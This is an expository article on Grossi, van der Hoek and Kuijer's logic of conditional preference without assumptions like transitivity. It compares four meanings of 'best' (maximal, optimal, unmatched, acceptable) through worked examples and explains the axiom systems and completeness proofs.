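# Grossi, van der Hoek and Kuijer's logic of general preference relations

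## The question, the models and the language

Preference logic studies valid reasoning about what is better than what. It starts from comparisons between two alternatives, such as whether one outcome is at least as desirable as another, one hypothesis is at least as plausible as another, or one strategy defeats another. People use such comparisons to draw conclusions about the best alternatives, usually under some condition, such as the best route home when the bridge is closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) starts its history of the subject with Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright. Von Wright published *The Logic of Preference* in 1963.

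Most of the logics that followed assume that preferences never form a cycle and that there is always a best alternative. Grossi, van der Hoek and Kuijer (2022) drop these assumptions in *Reasoning about general preference relations* and ask what still follows from statements about the best alternatives.

The question matters most when nobody knows the ranking itself. A person can often say what they would believe, or what they ought to do, under various conditions without being able to write down the ranking behind those answers. An observer who has only the answers may want to know which further answers follow from them, and whether the answers are consistent with one another. If they lead to a contradiction on the assumption that the ranking is, say, free of cycles, then no cycle-free ranking fits them.

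### Models

A model has three parts, written (S, ≼, V). S is a set of states, which can be possible worlds, strategies, boxers or laws a politician might choose between. ≼ is a preference relation between states, where s ≼ t means that t is weakly preferred to s, that is, at least as good as s in whatever sense of "good" is at issue. The valuation V assigns to each basic sentence p the set of states where p is true.

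Between two different states s and t there are four possibilities. If s ≼ t holds and t ≼ s does not, t is strictly preferred to s, written s ≺ t. If only t ≼ s holds, s is strictly preferred to t, written t ≺ s. If both hold, the states are tied, and if neither holds, they are incomparable. A chooser may feel much the same about a tie and an incomparability, having no reason to switch in either case, but the two cases differ in whether ≼ holds. Parent (2024), in *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation*, gives this as the advantage of starting from the weak relation ≼, since a logic that starts from ≺ alone has trouble distinguishing ties from incomparabilities.

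The definition of a model puts no condition on ≼. Three conditions serve as optional extras, and for each of them there is a small example with three items in which it fails and the other two hold. (In these examples every item is also weakly preferred to itself. Nothing in the logic turns on that, since a boxer who has beaten everyone else has beaten everyone.)

- ≼ is *transitive* if s ≼ t and t ≼ u together imply s ≼ u. The cycle rock ≺ paper ≺ scissors ≺ rock breaks this. Transitivity would require rock ≼ scissors, and scissors ≺ rock excludes it.
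- ≼ is *total* if any two distinct alternatives are related in at least one direction. Take three flats: one cheap but far from work, one near but expensive, one both far and expensive. The third is worse than either of the others. For a tenant with no rate of exchange between rent and travel, the first two are incomparable.
- ≼ is *antisymmetric* if no two distinct alternatives are tied. Two job candidates with equal marks, and a third with lower marks, break it.

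### Should preferences be transitive?

A majority can have cyclic preferences even when every voter's ranking is transitive. Suppose Ann ranks x above y above z, Ben ranks y above z above x, and Cem ranks z above x above y. Ann and Cem prefer x to y, Ann and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Cem prefer z to x, so the majority preference is cyclic. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it applies to belief as well as choice. Grossi, van der Hoek and Kuijer (2020), in *Logics of Preference when There Is No Best*, note that a rational agent who takes plausibility from a majority of experts can end up with a cyclic ordering, as can one who makes a noisy estimate of a transitive order. Defeat between strategies can also be cyclic, even in games as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

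Ties raise a different problem. Parent cites Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who is repeatedly offered $10,000 to turn up his torture by an increment too small to detect. Each setting feels the same as the one before it, but the last feels nothing like the first. If "feels the same" counts as a tie, ties are not transitive. Some moral philosophers have also given up the transitivity of "better than", in their case to avoid what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of ten billion excellent lives, some far larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. The argument for this conclusion relies on a long series of small apparent improvements, and without transitivity the last population need not be better than the first.

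Parent also reports two considerations in favor of transitivity. The first is Donald Davidson and John Broome's view that transitivity is a conceptual truth, part of what "at least as good as" means. The second is the money pump, an argument from Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. An agent who has the preferences a ≺ b ≺ c ≺ a and starts with a will pay a dollar to exchange a for b, another to exchange b for c, and a third to exchange c for a. She ends up with a again and is three dollars poorer.

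The money-pump argument proves less than its inventors wanted, because it needs a cycle of preferences and a relation can fail to be transitive without containing one. Let a ≺ b ≺ c, with a and c incomparable. Transitivity fails, yet an agent who has traded up to c will not pay to return to a. Parent cites the economist Walter Bossert for the exact condition that protects an agent from the pump. This condition, Suzumura consistency, forbids only cycles that contain at least one strict preference. The conceptual claim is about goodness and does not apply to a relation of defeat. Nobody misuses a word by saying that paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. A committee that votes by majority can also be pumped, which is a good reason for it to change its procedure, but the majority's preferences remain cyclic until it does.

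Parent takes no side on whether to keep transitivity, while Grossi and colleagues make it depend on the application. They accept it for the judgements of a single rational agent, but reject it as a general assumption for defeat relations, the pooled judgements of a group and irrational agents. Totality is often reasonable when a single characteristic fixes the order, and usually unreasonable when several incomparable characteristics do. Antisymmetry typically needs a tie-breaking mechanism. Deciding case by case seems right for a logic meant to serve all these uses. It also lets an observer test whether someone's stated beliefs are consistent in general but inconsistent once transitivity is added.

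### The language

Formulas combine basic sentences using the usual "not", "or", "and" and "if … then". The symbol ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true and ⊥ for one that is always false. The language also has two other operators.

The universal operator □φ means that φ is true in every state of the model, and ◇φ means that φ is true in at least one. The conditional operator B(φ | ψ) means that all the best alternatives satisfying ψ also satisfy φ. P(φ | ψ) abbreviates ¬B(¬φ | ψ) and means that at least one of the best alternatives satisfying ψ also satisfies φ. When ψ is ⊤, both conditional operators concern the best alternatives overall. Grossi and colleagues use four meanings of "best" (maximal, optimal, unmatched and acceptable). The examples below give the same results under all four, except where a meaning is named.

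How to read the formulas depends on what ≼ compares:

| What ≼ ranks | B(φ \| ψ) | P(φ \| ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| States by plausibility to an agent | Given ψ, the agent believes φ | Given ψ, the agent does not believe ¬φ |
| Outcomes by the preference of an agent or society | Given ψ, φ is obligatory | Given ψ, φ is permitted |
| Strategies by defeat | Among strategies satisfying ψ, rational play requires φ | Among strategies satisfying ψ, playing one that satisfies φ can be rational |

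The second reading is the oldest in this tradition, and a puzzle Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 illustrates its use. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, describes a man who ought to go and help his neighbours (h). If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming (t). If he does not go, he ought not to tell them so. A ranking of the four possible worlds with "goes and tells" at the top, "tells and stays at home" at the bottom, and the other two in between makes B(h | ⊤), B(t | h) and B(¬t | ¬h), which express these three obligations, all true.

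B(t | ⊤) is also true, because he tells them in the best world of all, but B(t | ¬h) is false. So a conclusion that holds under one condition can fail when the condition becomes more specific, which cannot happen with an ordinary "if … then". A logic that sorts worlds only into good and bad ones also cannot represent what the man should do once he has failed to go, which is why Bengt Hansson and others ranked worlds instead.

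### When nothing is best

Suppose someone may name any whole number and will receive that many pounds. Every choice is worse than the next one up, so there is no best choice. The statement "all the best choices satisfy φ" is then vacuously true for every φ, even ⊥. In symbols, B(⊥ | ⊤) holds.

Taken literally, this formula would impose an obligation to bring about the impossible under the second reading. Grossi and colleagues suggest treating B(⊥ | ψ) instead as a warning that the preference relation gives no specific recommendation for the case where ψ holds. The person naming a number should settle for one that is large enough, and practical considerations outside the logic have to determine how large that is. The formula also holds when no state satisfies ψ, so the informative version is ◇ψ ∧ B(⊥ | ψ), which means that there are ψ-states and none of them is best.

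Traditional logics of obligation include the principle B(φ | ψ) → P(φ | ψ), that whatever is obligatory is permitted. In this logic the principle fails exactly when there is no best ψ-state. In the number game, for example, naming an even number is obligatory and so is naming an odd one, but neither is permitted, because permission requires a best choice of that kind and there are no best choices. Adding the premise P(⊤ | ψ), which holds exactly when a best ψ-state exists, restores the principle for a particular ψ.

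Earlier authors mostly secured the principle by imposing a general requirement on models, the limit assumption, which has two main forms. *Limitedness* requires every non-empty set of alternatives to have a best member. *Smoothness* is stronger and requires each member of the set either to be best in it or to be worse than a member that is best. If "best" means maximal (nothing in the set is strictly preferred to it), the trio that escaped the money pump satisfies limitedness but violates smoothness. With a ≺ b ≺ c, and a and c incomparable, every non-empty selection from the three has a maximal member. But in the full set only c is maximal, and only b is better than a.

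David Lewis, who named the limit assumption, was among those who objected to it. Infinite ascending chains, like the one in the number game, violate it, as do finite cycles when "best" means maximal. Grossi and colleagues want to cover both cases, so they do not assume it.

### Rankings that change from state to state

With a single relation for the whole model, B(φ | ψ) is true in every state or in none. Putting one B inside another therefore adds nothing to what the language can express, because one can replace the inner formula with ⊤ or ⊥. For instance, B(p ∧ B(φ | ψ) | χ) amounts to B(p | χ) if B(φ | ψ) is true, and to B(⊥ | χ) if it is false.

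Nesting becomes useful once each state s has its own relation ≼ₛ. Grossi and colleagues use this to model preferences about one's own preferences. Dave likes sugary drinks but, for the sake of his health, would prefer not to like them. There are four states:

- L: he likes them and has none (the actual state).
- LD: he likes them and has one.
- D: he has one and does not like them.
- N: he neither likes them nor has one.

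In L and LD, where he likes sugary drinks, his ranking from worst to best is L ≺ N ≺ LD ≺ D. He wants a drink above all, and other things being equal he would rather not be a person who likes them. In D and N the ranking is LD ≺ L ≺ D ≺ N. (The published example prints D and N the wrong way round in this second ranking; its conclusion needs the order given here.)

Let d mean that Dave has a drink. In the actual state L, the best state is D, so B(d | ⊤) is true, meaning that he wants a drink. But D has its own ranking, with N at the top, so B(¬d | ⊤) is true in D. B(B(¬d | ⊤) | ⊤) is therefore also true in L, meaning that in the best state he would want no drink. If all states shared a single relation, both formulas could be true in L only if no state were best. If some state were best, B(¬d | ⊤) would be true there and therefore everywhere, so that state would have to satisfy both d and ¬d.

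Giving each agent its own relation is even simpler and needs only a subscript on B. Grossi and colleagues believe that all their results still hold under both changes, with one axiom removed if the relation varies by state, but they prove them for a single relation.

### What a complete set of rules would do

A formula φ can follow from a set of premises Γ in two senses. Γ entails φ if φ is true in every state of every model where all of Γ is true. φ is derivable from Γ if a finite list of formulas ends in φ and each item is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier items. Rules are *sound* if every derivable formula is entailed, and *strongly complete* if every entailed formula is derivable, even when Γ is infinite.

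Because the rules are sound and complete, a reasoner can use them without considering individual rankings. If the rules derive φ from the premises, then φ is true under every ranking that makes the premises true. If they cannot derive it, some ranking makes all the premises true and φ false.

The clause about infinite sets makes strong completeness harder to achieve. A finite derivation uses finitely many premises, so if an infinite set entails something that no finite part of it entails, no system of finite proofs can be both sound and strongly complete. One of the 32 cases that Grossi and colleagues examine has such an infinite set. *Weak* completeness, which requires only that the rules derive every formula true in all models, could still be attainable there.

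Lewis and Wolfgang Spohn gave the first complete systems for B, after Sven Danielsson (1968) and Hansson (1969) had introduced the ranking of worlds into the logic of obligation. Their axioms were for relations that are reflexive, transitive and total and satisfy the limit assumption. Later work relaxed these requirements a few at a time. By 2013 Parent had strongly complete systems for relations that need only be reflexive, or reflexive and transitive, though they still had to satisfy smoothness.

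In a paper for the knowledge representation conference KR 2020, Grossi and colleagues removed smoothness and every other condition. They gave one axiom system, MOU, for the maximal, optimal and unmatched readings of "best", and another, ACC, for the acceptable reading. Their 2022 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* keeps both systems and adds cases constrained by every combination of transitivity, totality and antisymmetry. It gives the further axioms these cases need and proves that one combination has no sound and strongly complete system.

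## Four meanings of "best"

A boxer might count as the best in a tournament for having beaten everyone else, for never having lost, or for having beaten everyone who ever beat them. These standards can pick out different boxers. Write s ≼ t when s has lost a fight to t. Two boxers who have each beaten the other are then tied, and two who have never met are incomparable. The three standards match three of the four meanings of "best" that Grossi and colleagues compare. A member s of a set X is

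- *optimal* in X if s is weakly preferred to every other member of X (s has beaten everyone else);
- *unmatched* in X if no other member of X is weakly preferred to s (s has never lost);
- *maximal* in X if no member of X is strictly preferred to s (s has avenged every loss);
- *acceptable* in X if s belongs to a minimal retentive set in X.

In B(φ | ψ), X is the set of states where ψ is true. Earlier logicians worked with maximal and optimal alternatives. As far as Grossi and colleagues know, nobody had studied unmatched ones, and acceptability was new to this kind of logic.

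A part Y of X is *retentive* if no member of X outside Y is strictly preferred to a member of Y. Someone who starts in Y and keeps moving to strictly better alternatives in X will therefore never leave Y. An alternative is best in this sense if it belongs to a *minimal* retentive set, one with no smaller non-empty retentive set inside it. Minimality is needed because the whole of X is always retentive.

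### Four small models

Each of the first three models below has a loser, an option to which every other option is strictly preferred. The fourth is the number game, in which every choice is worse than the next.

| Model | Maximal | Optimal | Unmatched | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y at the top, incomparable | x, y | none | x, y | x, y |
| x and y at the top, tied | x, y | x, y | none | x, y |
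| x ≺ y ≺ z ≺ x above the loser | none | none | none | x, y, z |
| An endless ascending chain | none | none | none | none |

When x and y are incomparable, neither is weakly preferred to the other, so neither is optimal and both are unmatched. When they are tied, both are optimal and neither is unmatched. More generally, replacing every tie in a model with an incomparability, and every incomparability with a tie, makes the optimal alternatives unmatched and the unmatched ones optimal. Maximality and acceptability depend only on strict preferences, so the swap does not affect them.

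In the cycle, each of x, y and z has something strictly better, so none of them is best in the first three senses. But nothing outside the cycle is strictly preferred to anything in it, and no smaller part of it is retentive, so all three are acceptable.

Acceptability also picks nothing from the endless chain. A retentive set that contains 3 must also contain every larger number. Removing 3 leaves a smaller retentive set, removing 4 leaves a still smaller one, and so on, so no retentive set is minimal. Economists usually require a choice function, a rule for picking from sets, to pick something from every non-empty set. None of the four meanings meets this requirement.

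### How the meanings are related

Every optimal alternative is maximal, because if s is weakly preferred to t, then t cannot be strictly preferred to s. Every unmatched alternative is also maximal, since strict preference implies weak preference. Every maximal alternative is acceptable. If nothing is strictly preferred to s, the set containing only s is retentive, and it has no smaller non-empty subset. The four models provide counterexamples to every other inclusion.

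Each of the three optional constraints on ≼ removes one of these differences. Suppose s is maximal and t is any other member of the set. If ≼ is total, then s ≼ t or t ≼ s. If only s ≼ t held, t would be strictly preferred to s, which is impossible because s is maximal. So t ≼ s, and s is optimal. If ≼ is antisymmetric, s ≼ t would rule out t ≼ s, and t would again be strictly preferred to s. So s ≼ t fails, and s is unmatched.

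Transitivity makes every acceptable alternative maximal. Suppose s belongs to a minimal retentive set Y and some t is strictly preferred to s. Then Y must contain t. Let Z be the set containing t and everything strictly preferred to t. By transitivity, anything strictly preferred to a member of Z is strictly preferred to t, so Z is retentive. Z lies inside Y but leaves out s, which contradicts the minimality of Y. Hence nothing is strictly preferred to s.

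The four meanings coincide under all three constraints. Without those constraints, the choice between them can matter a good deal, and acceptability has one clear advantage because every finite, non-empty set has an acceptable member. To find one, we start with the whole set, which is retentive, and keep moving to a smaller non-empty retentive set inside it for as long as there is one. Because the set is finite, this process must end at a minimal retentive set, whose members are acceptable.

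### Ordering food for friends

Bob is ordering food for a group of friends and has a weak obligation to order the best. A majority prefers pizza to curry, curry to fries and fries to pizza. A majority also prefers each of these to burgers.

If "best" means maximal, optimal or unmatched, there is no best dish, so B(⊥ | ⊤) is true. Grossi and colleagues read this formula as "there are no coherent obligations". Bob therefore has no effective obligation to avoid burgers, even though they lose to every other dish. If "best" means acceptable, Bob may order pizza, curry or fries, which form the only minimal retentive set, but not burgers.

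Then the pizza place turns out to be closed. Among curry, fries and burgers, a majority prefers curry to each of the others, so curry is best in all four senses, and P(c | ¬p) and B(c | ¬p) are true. If the curry house had closed instead, fries would have won, and if only fries had been unavailable, pizza would have won.

We can test whether an alternative s is acceptable without mentioning sets. If we start at s and repeatedly move to a strictly better alternative, s is acceptable exactly when, wherever such moves lead, further moves can lead back to s. Grossi and colleagues require a way back only from alternatives directly better than s, which is too weak. Suppose the friends consider a fifth dish, sushi. A majority prefers it to pizza and to burgers, but the friends split evenly between sushi and curry and between sushi and fries. Pizza is still the only dish directly better than curry,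 and one can get from pizza back to curry through fries, so curry passes the weaker test. But one can also move from pizza to sushi, and nothing is better than sushi, so there is no way back to curry and only sushi is acceptable.

Acceptability can also be too generous. Let three friends have these rankings:

- Ann: fries, fresh pizza, reheated pizza, curry.
- Ben: fresh pizza, reheated pizza, curry, fries.
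- Cem: curry, fries, fresh pizza, reheated pizza.

All three prefer fresh pizza to reheated. Yet reheated pizza beats curry by two votes to one, curry beats fries, and fries beat fresh pizza, so the four dishes form a cycle and all are acceptable. Bob would be permitted to order reheated pizza although everyone would rather have it fresh. Acceptability ruled out burgers because they lost to every dish in the cycle, but a poor option that beats even one of those dishes is acceptable.

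### When an option disappears

Fries were acceptable only while pizza was available. This violates the economist Amartya Sen's condition α, which requires that a best member of a set remain best in any smaller set that still contains it. For instance, the tallest person in a country must also be the tallest in their own town.

The maximal, optimal and unmatched meanings all satisfy condition α, and Shoham's rule, an axiom for these three meanings, depends on it. Under each meaning, s is best if it passes a separate comparison with every other member, so it remains best when some of the others are removed. Acceptability is different because the route back to s may go through other members of its retentive set, and removing them can break that route.

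Grossi and colleagues show the effect with Hearthstone, a digital card game in which each player builds a 30-card deck before the match. They simplify the game as of spring 2019 to five decks. Combo Warrior usually beats Control Warrior, Control Warrior usually beats Tempo Rogue, and Tempo Rogue usually beats Combo Warrior. Zoo Warlock loses to Control Warrior. Control Rogue loses to every other deck, and experienced players would choose it only as a joke.

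Grossi and colleagues write that Zoo Warlock is even with Combo Warrior and with Control Rogue, but it can't be even with Control Rogue if Control Rogue loses to every other deck. They probably meant Tempo Rogue, since their results hold only if Zoo Warlock is even with that deck.

With all five decks allowed, the three in the cycle are acceptable and the other two are not. Some tournaments then banned Elysiana, a card in the Control Warrior deck, because it made matches last too long. The ban takes Control Warrior out of the game and affects the remaining decks differently:

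- Tempo Rogue was playable and still is. It has lost only an opponent that usually beat it.
- Zoo Warlock becomes playable, because Control Warrior was the only deck it lost to.
- Combo Warrior stops being playable. The reason to play it was that it beat Control Warrior, and it still loses to Tempo Rogue.
- Control Rogue was unplayable and remains so.

Combo Warrior's case violates condition α, but Zoo Warlock's does not, because the condition only requires alternatives that were already best to remain so and allows others to join them. The result seems right as advice to players. A strategy can be worth playing because of what opponents are likely to play, and that reason goes away when the opponents change, so condition α is a poor requirement for such cases.

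Acceptability does satisfy a collective version of it. A minimal retentive set remains one when alternatives outside it are removed. Banning Zoo Warlock instead of Control Warrior would therefore have left all three decks in the cycle playable.

### Which meaning suits which agent

The unmatched meaning is rarely suitable for beliefs. Grossi and colleagues describe Alice, who is indoors and cannot see whether it is raining or whether the street is wet. She finds it most plausible that the street is dry and it is not raining. She considers the two states with a wet street, one with rain and one without, equally plausible. If she learned that the street was wet, she should consider both rain and no rain possible, and under the maximal, optimal and acceptable meanings she does. But neither of two tied states is unmatched, so under that meaning she would find nothing plausible and would believe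 everything, including contradictions.

Grossi and colleagues treat the other three as different standards of evidence. Optimality counts few states as plausible and so produces many beliefs, acceptability counts many as plausible and produces few beliefs, and maximality lies in between. Which to use depends on whether it is worse to take too many possibilities seriously or too few. All three work for Alice because her two states are tied. If she could not compare them, neither would be optimal, and optimality would give her contradictory beliefs, as unmatchedness does when they are tied. Maximality looks like the safer choice for someone who cannot compare the plausibility of some states.

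The unmatched meaning suits cases where a single defeat counts against an option, whatever else has happened. In boxing, being undefeated matters a great deal, and a boxer who has avenged a loss still has it on the record. A politician choosing between laws may be in a similar position. Let s ≼ t mean that if the politician enacts s, a majority of voters will blame them for not enacting t. An unmatched law avoids all such blame. Blame for not enacting t counts against s even if the voters would also have complained about t.

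Acceptability is for relations that may contain cycles, especially group preferences and the defeat of one strategy by another. Voting theory and game theory already had the idea. The acceptable alternatives under a majority relation form what voting theorists call the Schwartz set. In their 2020 conference paper, Grossi and colleagues had linked minimal retentive sets to Smith sets instead. Members of a Smith set must beat every outsider, whereas members of a retentive set may also tie with outsiders, so the two can differ when there are ties. In game theory, minimal retentive sets are known as sink equilibria. Players who keep switching to better replies may never settle on one outcome, but they can end up moving among a set of outcomes that they never leave.

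Grossi and colleagues propose two further meanings for future study. A *unique best* alternative is both optimal and unmatched, that is, strictly preferred to all the others. None of the four small models has one, but curry becomes one when the pizza place closes. An alternative is *weakly acceptable* if it is acceptable or if nothing in the set is. With this meaning, every non-empty set, even an infinite one, has a best member, which restores the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. But every choice in the number game would then count as best, including asking for one pound.

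### Choosing from sets and ranking sets

A preference relation compares single alternatives, but a sentence such as "Bob does not order burgers" can be true of several. The logic handles such sentences by selecting the best states, so B(φ | ψ) depends only on the best ψ-states. It never ranks one set above another. The closest it comes is a formula such as B(φ | φ ∨ ψ), which means that the best states satisfying φ or ψ all satisfy φ.

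Other preference logics do rank sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this preference lifting. Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, lists more than a dozen rules for it. Under one rule, a set D is at least as good as a set C if every member of D is weakly preferred to every member of C. This is so demanding that a set containing a gold and a bronze medal is not even at least as good as itself, because bronze is not weakly preferred to gold. Another rule requires only that for every member of C, some member of D is weakly preferred to it. Chang assumes that the relation between single alternatives is transitive and that each alternative is weakly preferred to itself, and shows that the ranking of sets under the second rule also has both properties.

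Ranking sets can give an answer where selection gives none. In the number game, the second rule ranks the set of even numbers equal to the set of odd numbers, since every number in one is smaller than some number in the other. It ranks both strictly above the set of numbers from 1 to 100. The logic of "best" shows only that neither the even numbers nor the odd numbers have a best choice.

But someone has to choose the rule, and the choice can change the result even when the ranking of alternatives stays the same. Chang applies this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease threatening 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the first programme when the outcomes are described in terms of survivors, and the second when they are described in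 terms of deaths. On Chang's account, people compare the worst outcomes under the first description and the best outcomes under the second. This explains the reversal without any change in how people rank the outcomes, but it leaves out the probabilities, which a set of outcomes does not contain.

Reasonable requirements on a ranking of sets can also conflict. Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, discusses a result by Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik that needs only three objects. Suppose someone prefers gold to silver and silver to bronze. Dominance requires that removing the worst member of a set improves it and removing the best member makes it worse. Strict independence requires that adding the same new object to two sets preserves a strict preference between them. Dominance makes {bronze, silver} better than {bronze}, so after adding gold to both, the set of all three is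 better than {bronze, gold}. Dominance also makes {gold} better than {silver, gold}, so after adding bronze to both, {bronze, gold} is better than the set of all three. These two conclusions contradict each other, so no ranking of all the non-empty sets can satisfy both requirements.

Maly also points out that a set can stand for a bundle of items that the agent receives together, or for a range of possible outcomes, only one of which will occur. Dominance makes sense for outcomes but not for most bundles, since few people would mind getting a bronze medal in addition to a gold one.

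Ranking sets also does not remove a cycle among the alternatives. For Bob's four dishes, the second rule ranks {pizza, curry, fries} strictly above {burgers}, which agrees with acceptability. It also ranks any two dishes from the cycle strictly above the third. But it ranks one-member sets exactly as the majority ranks their members, so {pizza} is at least as good as {curry} and {curry} is at least as good as {fries}, yet {pizza} is not at least as good as {fries}. Chang's proof that this rule is transitive requires the underlying relation to be transitive. Any rule that compares one-member sets by comparing their members fails in the same way.

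## Rules of inference when nothing is assumed about preferences

Grossi and colleagues start from a system called BASE, whose rules are sound for all four meanings of "best" and for any preference relation at all. It contains ordinary propositional logic, including *modus ponens* (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ). It also contains S5, the standard logic for a universal operator like □, and the rule that if φ is derivable without premises, so is □φ. The other axioms concern B:

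| Axiom | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| R-Ext | □(φ ↔ ψ) → (B(χ \| φ) → B(χ \| ψ)) | Conditions that are true in the same states have the same best states |
| L-Ext | □(φ ↔ ψ) → (B(φ \| χ) → B(ψ \| χ)) | Conclusions that are true in the same states are interchangeable |
| Abs | B(φ \| ψ) ↔ □B(φ \| ψ) | The whole model has one ranking |
| K | B(φ → ψ \| χ) → (B(φ \| χ) → B(ψ \| χ)) | If the best χ-states all satisfy φ → ψ and all satisfy φ, they all satisfy ψ |
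| Id | B(φ \| φ) | The best φ-states are φ-states |
| Triv | B(⊤ \| φ) | The best φ-states satisfy whatever is always true |

Grossi and colleagues left Triv out of their 2020 conference paper. Although it looks obvious, it does not follow from the rules they gave there for acceptability. To see this, suppose B(φ | ψ) means that φ and ψ are true in exactly the same states. Every axiom of that system is then still true, but B(⊤ | p), an instance of Triv, is false unless p is true everywhere. The 2022 article adds Triv as an axiom.

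BASE is incomplete for each of the four meanings, because it barely connects what is best in one set with what is best in another. K, Id, Triv and L-Ext each involve a single condition, and R-Ext relates two conditions only if they are true in the same states. So BASE is sound even for a chooser whose choices from different sets are unrelated.

Suppose a diner picks soup from a menu of soup and salad, but picks nothing when soup is the only item. If "best" means "what the diner picks", all the axioms of BASE are true. B(soup | ⊤) and B(⊥ | soup) are also true, and B(⊥ | ⊤) is false. No preference relation can produce this combination under any of the four meanings of "best", but the combination is consistent in BASE.

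### Shoham's rule

For the maximal, optimal and unmatched meanings, one more axiom is enough. It is Shoham's rule, named after the computer scientist Yoav Shoham:

B(φ | ψ ∧ χ) → B(ψ → φ | χ)

If the best of the cheap restaurants in town are all Thai, then by Shoham's rule, any cheap restaurant among the best in town is Thai.

The rule follows from Sen's condition α, which all three meanings satisfy. Assume B(φ | ψ ∧ χ), and let s be any of the best χ-states. If ψ is false in s, then ψ → φ is true there. If ψ is true in s, then s belongs to the smaller set of states satisfying both ψ and χ, and by condition α it is best in that set too. So φ is true in s, and therefore ψ → φ is too.

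Adding Shoham's rule to BASE gives the system MOU, which allows reasoning by cases. Suppose Alice would believe the match is off if she learned that it was raining, and also if she learned that it was snowing. Then she would believe it if she learned only that it was raining or snowing. In symbols, B(χ | φ) and B(χ | ψ) together imply B(χ | φ ∨ ψ). Since φ is equivalent to φ ∧ (φ ∨ ψ), Shoham's rule takes us from B(χ | φ) to B(φ → χ | φ ∨ ψ), and likewise from B(χ | ψ) to B(ψ → χ | φ ∨ ψ). Id gives B(φ ∨ ψ | φ ∨ ψ), and K combines these three beliefs to give B(χ | φ ∨ ψ).

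MOU derives the same formulas as E, an older logic of obligation due to Lennart Åqvist, although Grossi and colleagues describe all their systems as new. E has the axiom □φ → B(φ | ψ) in place of L-Ext and Triv, and either version is easy to derive from the other. Parent had already proved, in *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F* (2014), that E is sound and complete for maximality and optimality with no conditions on the relation. Grossi and colleagues added a more direct proof, the unmatched meaning and the whole treatment of acceptability.

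### Why MOU is complete

Completeness requires a counterexample model for every conclusion that MOU cannot derive from given premises. For optimality, Grossi and colleagues build this model from *maximal consistent sets* of formulas. Such a set is consistent and contains, for every formula, either that formula or its negation, so it amounts to a complete description of a state. The model uses all the sets that agree on what is true everywhere. By Abs, these sets also agree on every formula of the form B(φ | ψ).

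Say that a description x *fits* φ if it contains every γ for which B(γ | φ) holds. Such a description should appear among the best φ-states. But the same description may also satisfy some other condition under which it should not be best, so one state per description is not enough. The states of the model are therefore pairs (x, φ), where x describes the state and φ is the condition under which this particular copy is meant to be best. The preference relation holds wherever the formulas do not forbid it: (x, φ) is weakly preferred to (y, ψ) unless

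- x does not fit φ, or
- ψ is true in x but φ is false in y.

If x fits δ, then (x, δ) is optimal among the δ-states, because neither exception applies when the other state satisfies δ. So the best δ-states include every description they should.

Suppose B(γ | δ) holds. We also have to check that every optimal δ-state satisfies γ. Let the copy (x, χ) be optimal among the δ-states. Then x fits χ and every δ-state satisfies χ, since otherwise one of the exceptions would stop (x, χ) from being weakly preferred to some other δ-state. So δ is equivalent to δ ∧ χ, and R-Ext gives B(γ | δ ∧ χ). Shoham's rule then gives B(δ → γ | χ). Because x fits χ, it contains δ → γ. It also contains δ, so it contains γ.

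This settles the case of optimality. For the other two meanings, Grossi and colleagues show how to convert a model for one meaning into a model that makes the same formulas true under another. Maximality is easy to start from because it depends only on strict preferences. Turning every incomparability into a tie makes the maximal states optimal, while turning every tie into an incomparability instead makes them unmatched.

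Converting to maximality takes more work, because a state can be maximal without being optimal or unmatched, and the new model has to prevent that. Consider Alice's two equally plausible states with a wet street, r (rain) and d (no rain). Neither is unmatched, but both are maximal. Replace each with three copies that agree on every basic sentence, and arrange the six copies in a strict cycle:

r₀ ≺ d₁ ≺ r₂ ≺ d₀ ≺ r₁ ≺ d₂ ≺ r₀

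Now every copy has something strictly better, so none is maximal, and B(⊥ | wet) is true in the new model under maximality, as it was in the old one under unmatchedness. Grossi and colleagues do this for every tied pair. If t was strictly preferred to s, every copy of t is strictly preferred to every copy of s. If two states were incomparable, there is no strict preference between their copies. To go from optimality to maximality, we instead put the incomparable pairs into cycles and leave the ties unchanged.

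Two copies of each state would be enough for a cycle of four, r₀ ≺ d₀ ≺ r₁ ≺ d₁ ≺ r₀. But r and d have different roles in that cycle, so we would have to choose for every pair which state has which role. With three copies, the same rule works for both states: each copy is worse than the next-numbered copy of the other state, with 0 coming after 2. Parent had used infinitely many copies of each state for a similar purpose, to make a relation total without changing which formulas are true under optimality.

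Any statements about what is best that are consistent under one of the three meanings are therefore consistent under the other two. So an observer who has only someone's statements, and knows nothing about the ranking, can never tell which meaning that person has in mind.

### Cut, the rule for acceptability

Condition α fails for acceptability, and so does Shoham's rule. A counterexample is the cycle s₁ ≺ s₂ ≺ s₃ ≺ s₁, with p true at s₁ and s₃, and q true only at s₁. If s₁ is rock, s₂ is paper and s₃ is scissors, then p can mean "hard" and q "rock". Among the hard options rock beats scissors, so only rock is acceptable and B(q | p) is true. Shoham's rule would then give B(p → q | ⊤), which means that every acceptable hard option is rock. This is false, because all three options are acceptable when paper is available, and scissors are hard but are not rock.

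Reasoning by cases fails in the same example. Scissors are acceptable overall, even though they are not acceptable among the hard options and are not a soft option. Someone who uses acceptability as a standard for belief could therefore fail to believe something now, even though they would believe it if they learned p and would also believe it if they learned ¬p.

In place of Shoham's rule, Grossi and colleagues add a weaker axiom, Cut:

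(B(φ | ψ) ∧ B(χ | φ ∧ ψ)) → B(χ | ψ)

If the best ψ-states all satisfy φ, then whatever is true of all the best states satisfying both φ and ψ is also true of all the best ψ-states. For example, Bob knows that no acceptable dish is a burger. If every acceptable dish is vegetarian once he has crossed burgers off the menu, then every acceptable dish on the full menu is vegetarian too.

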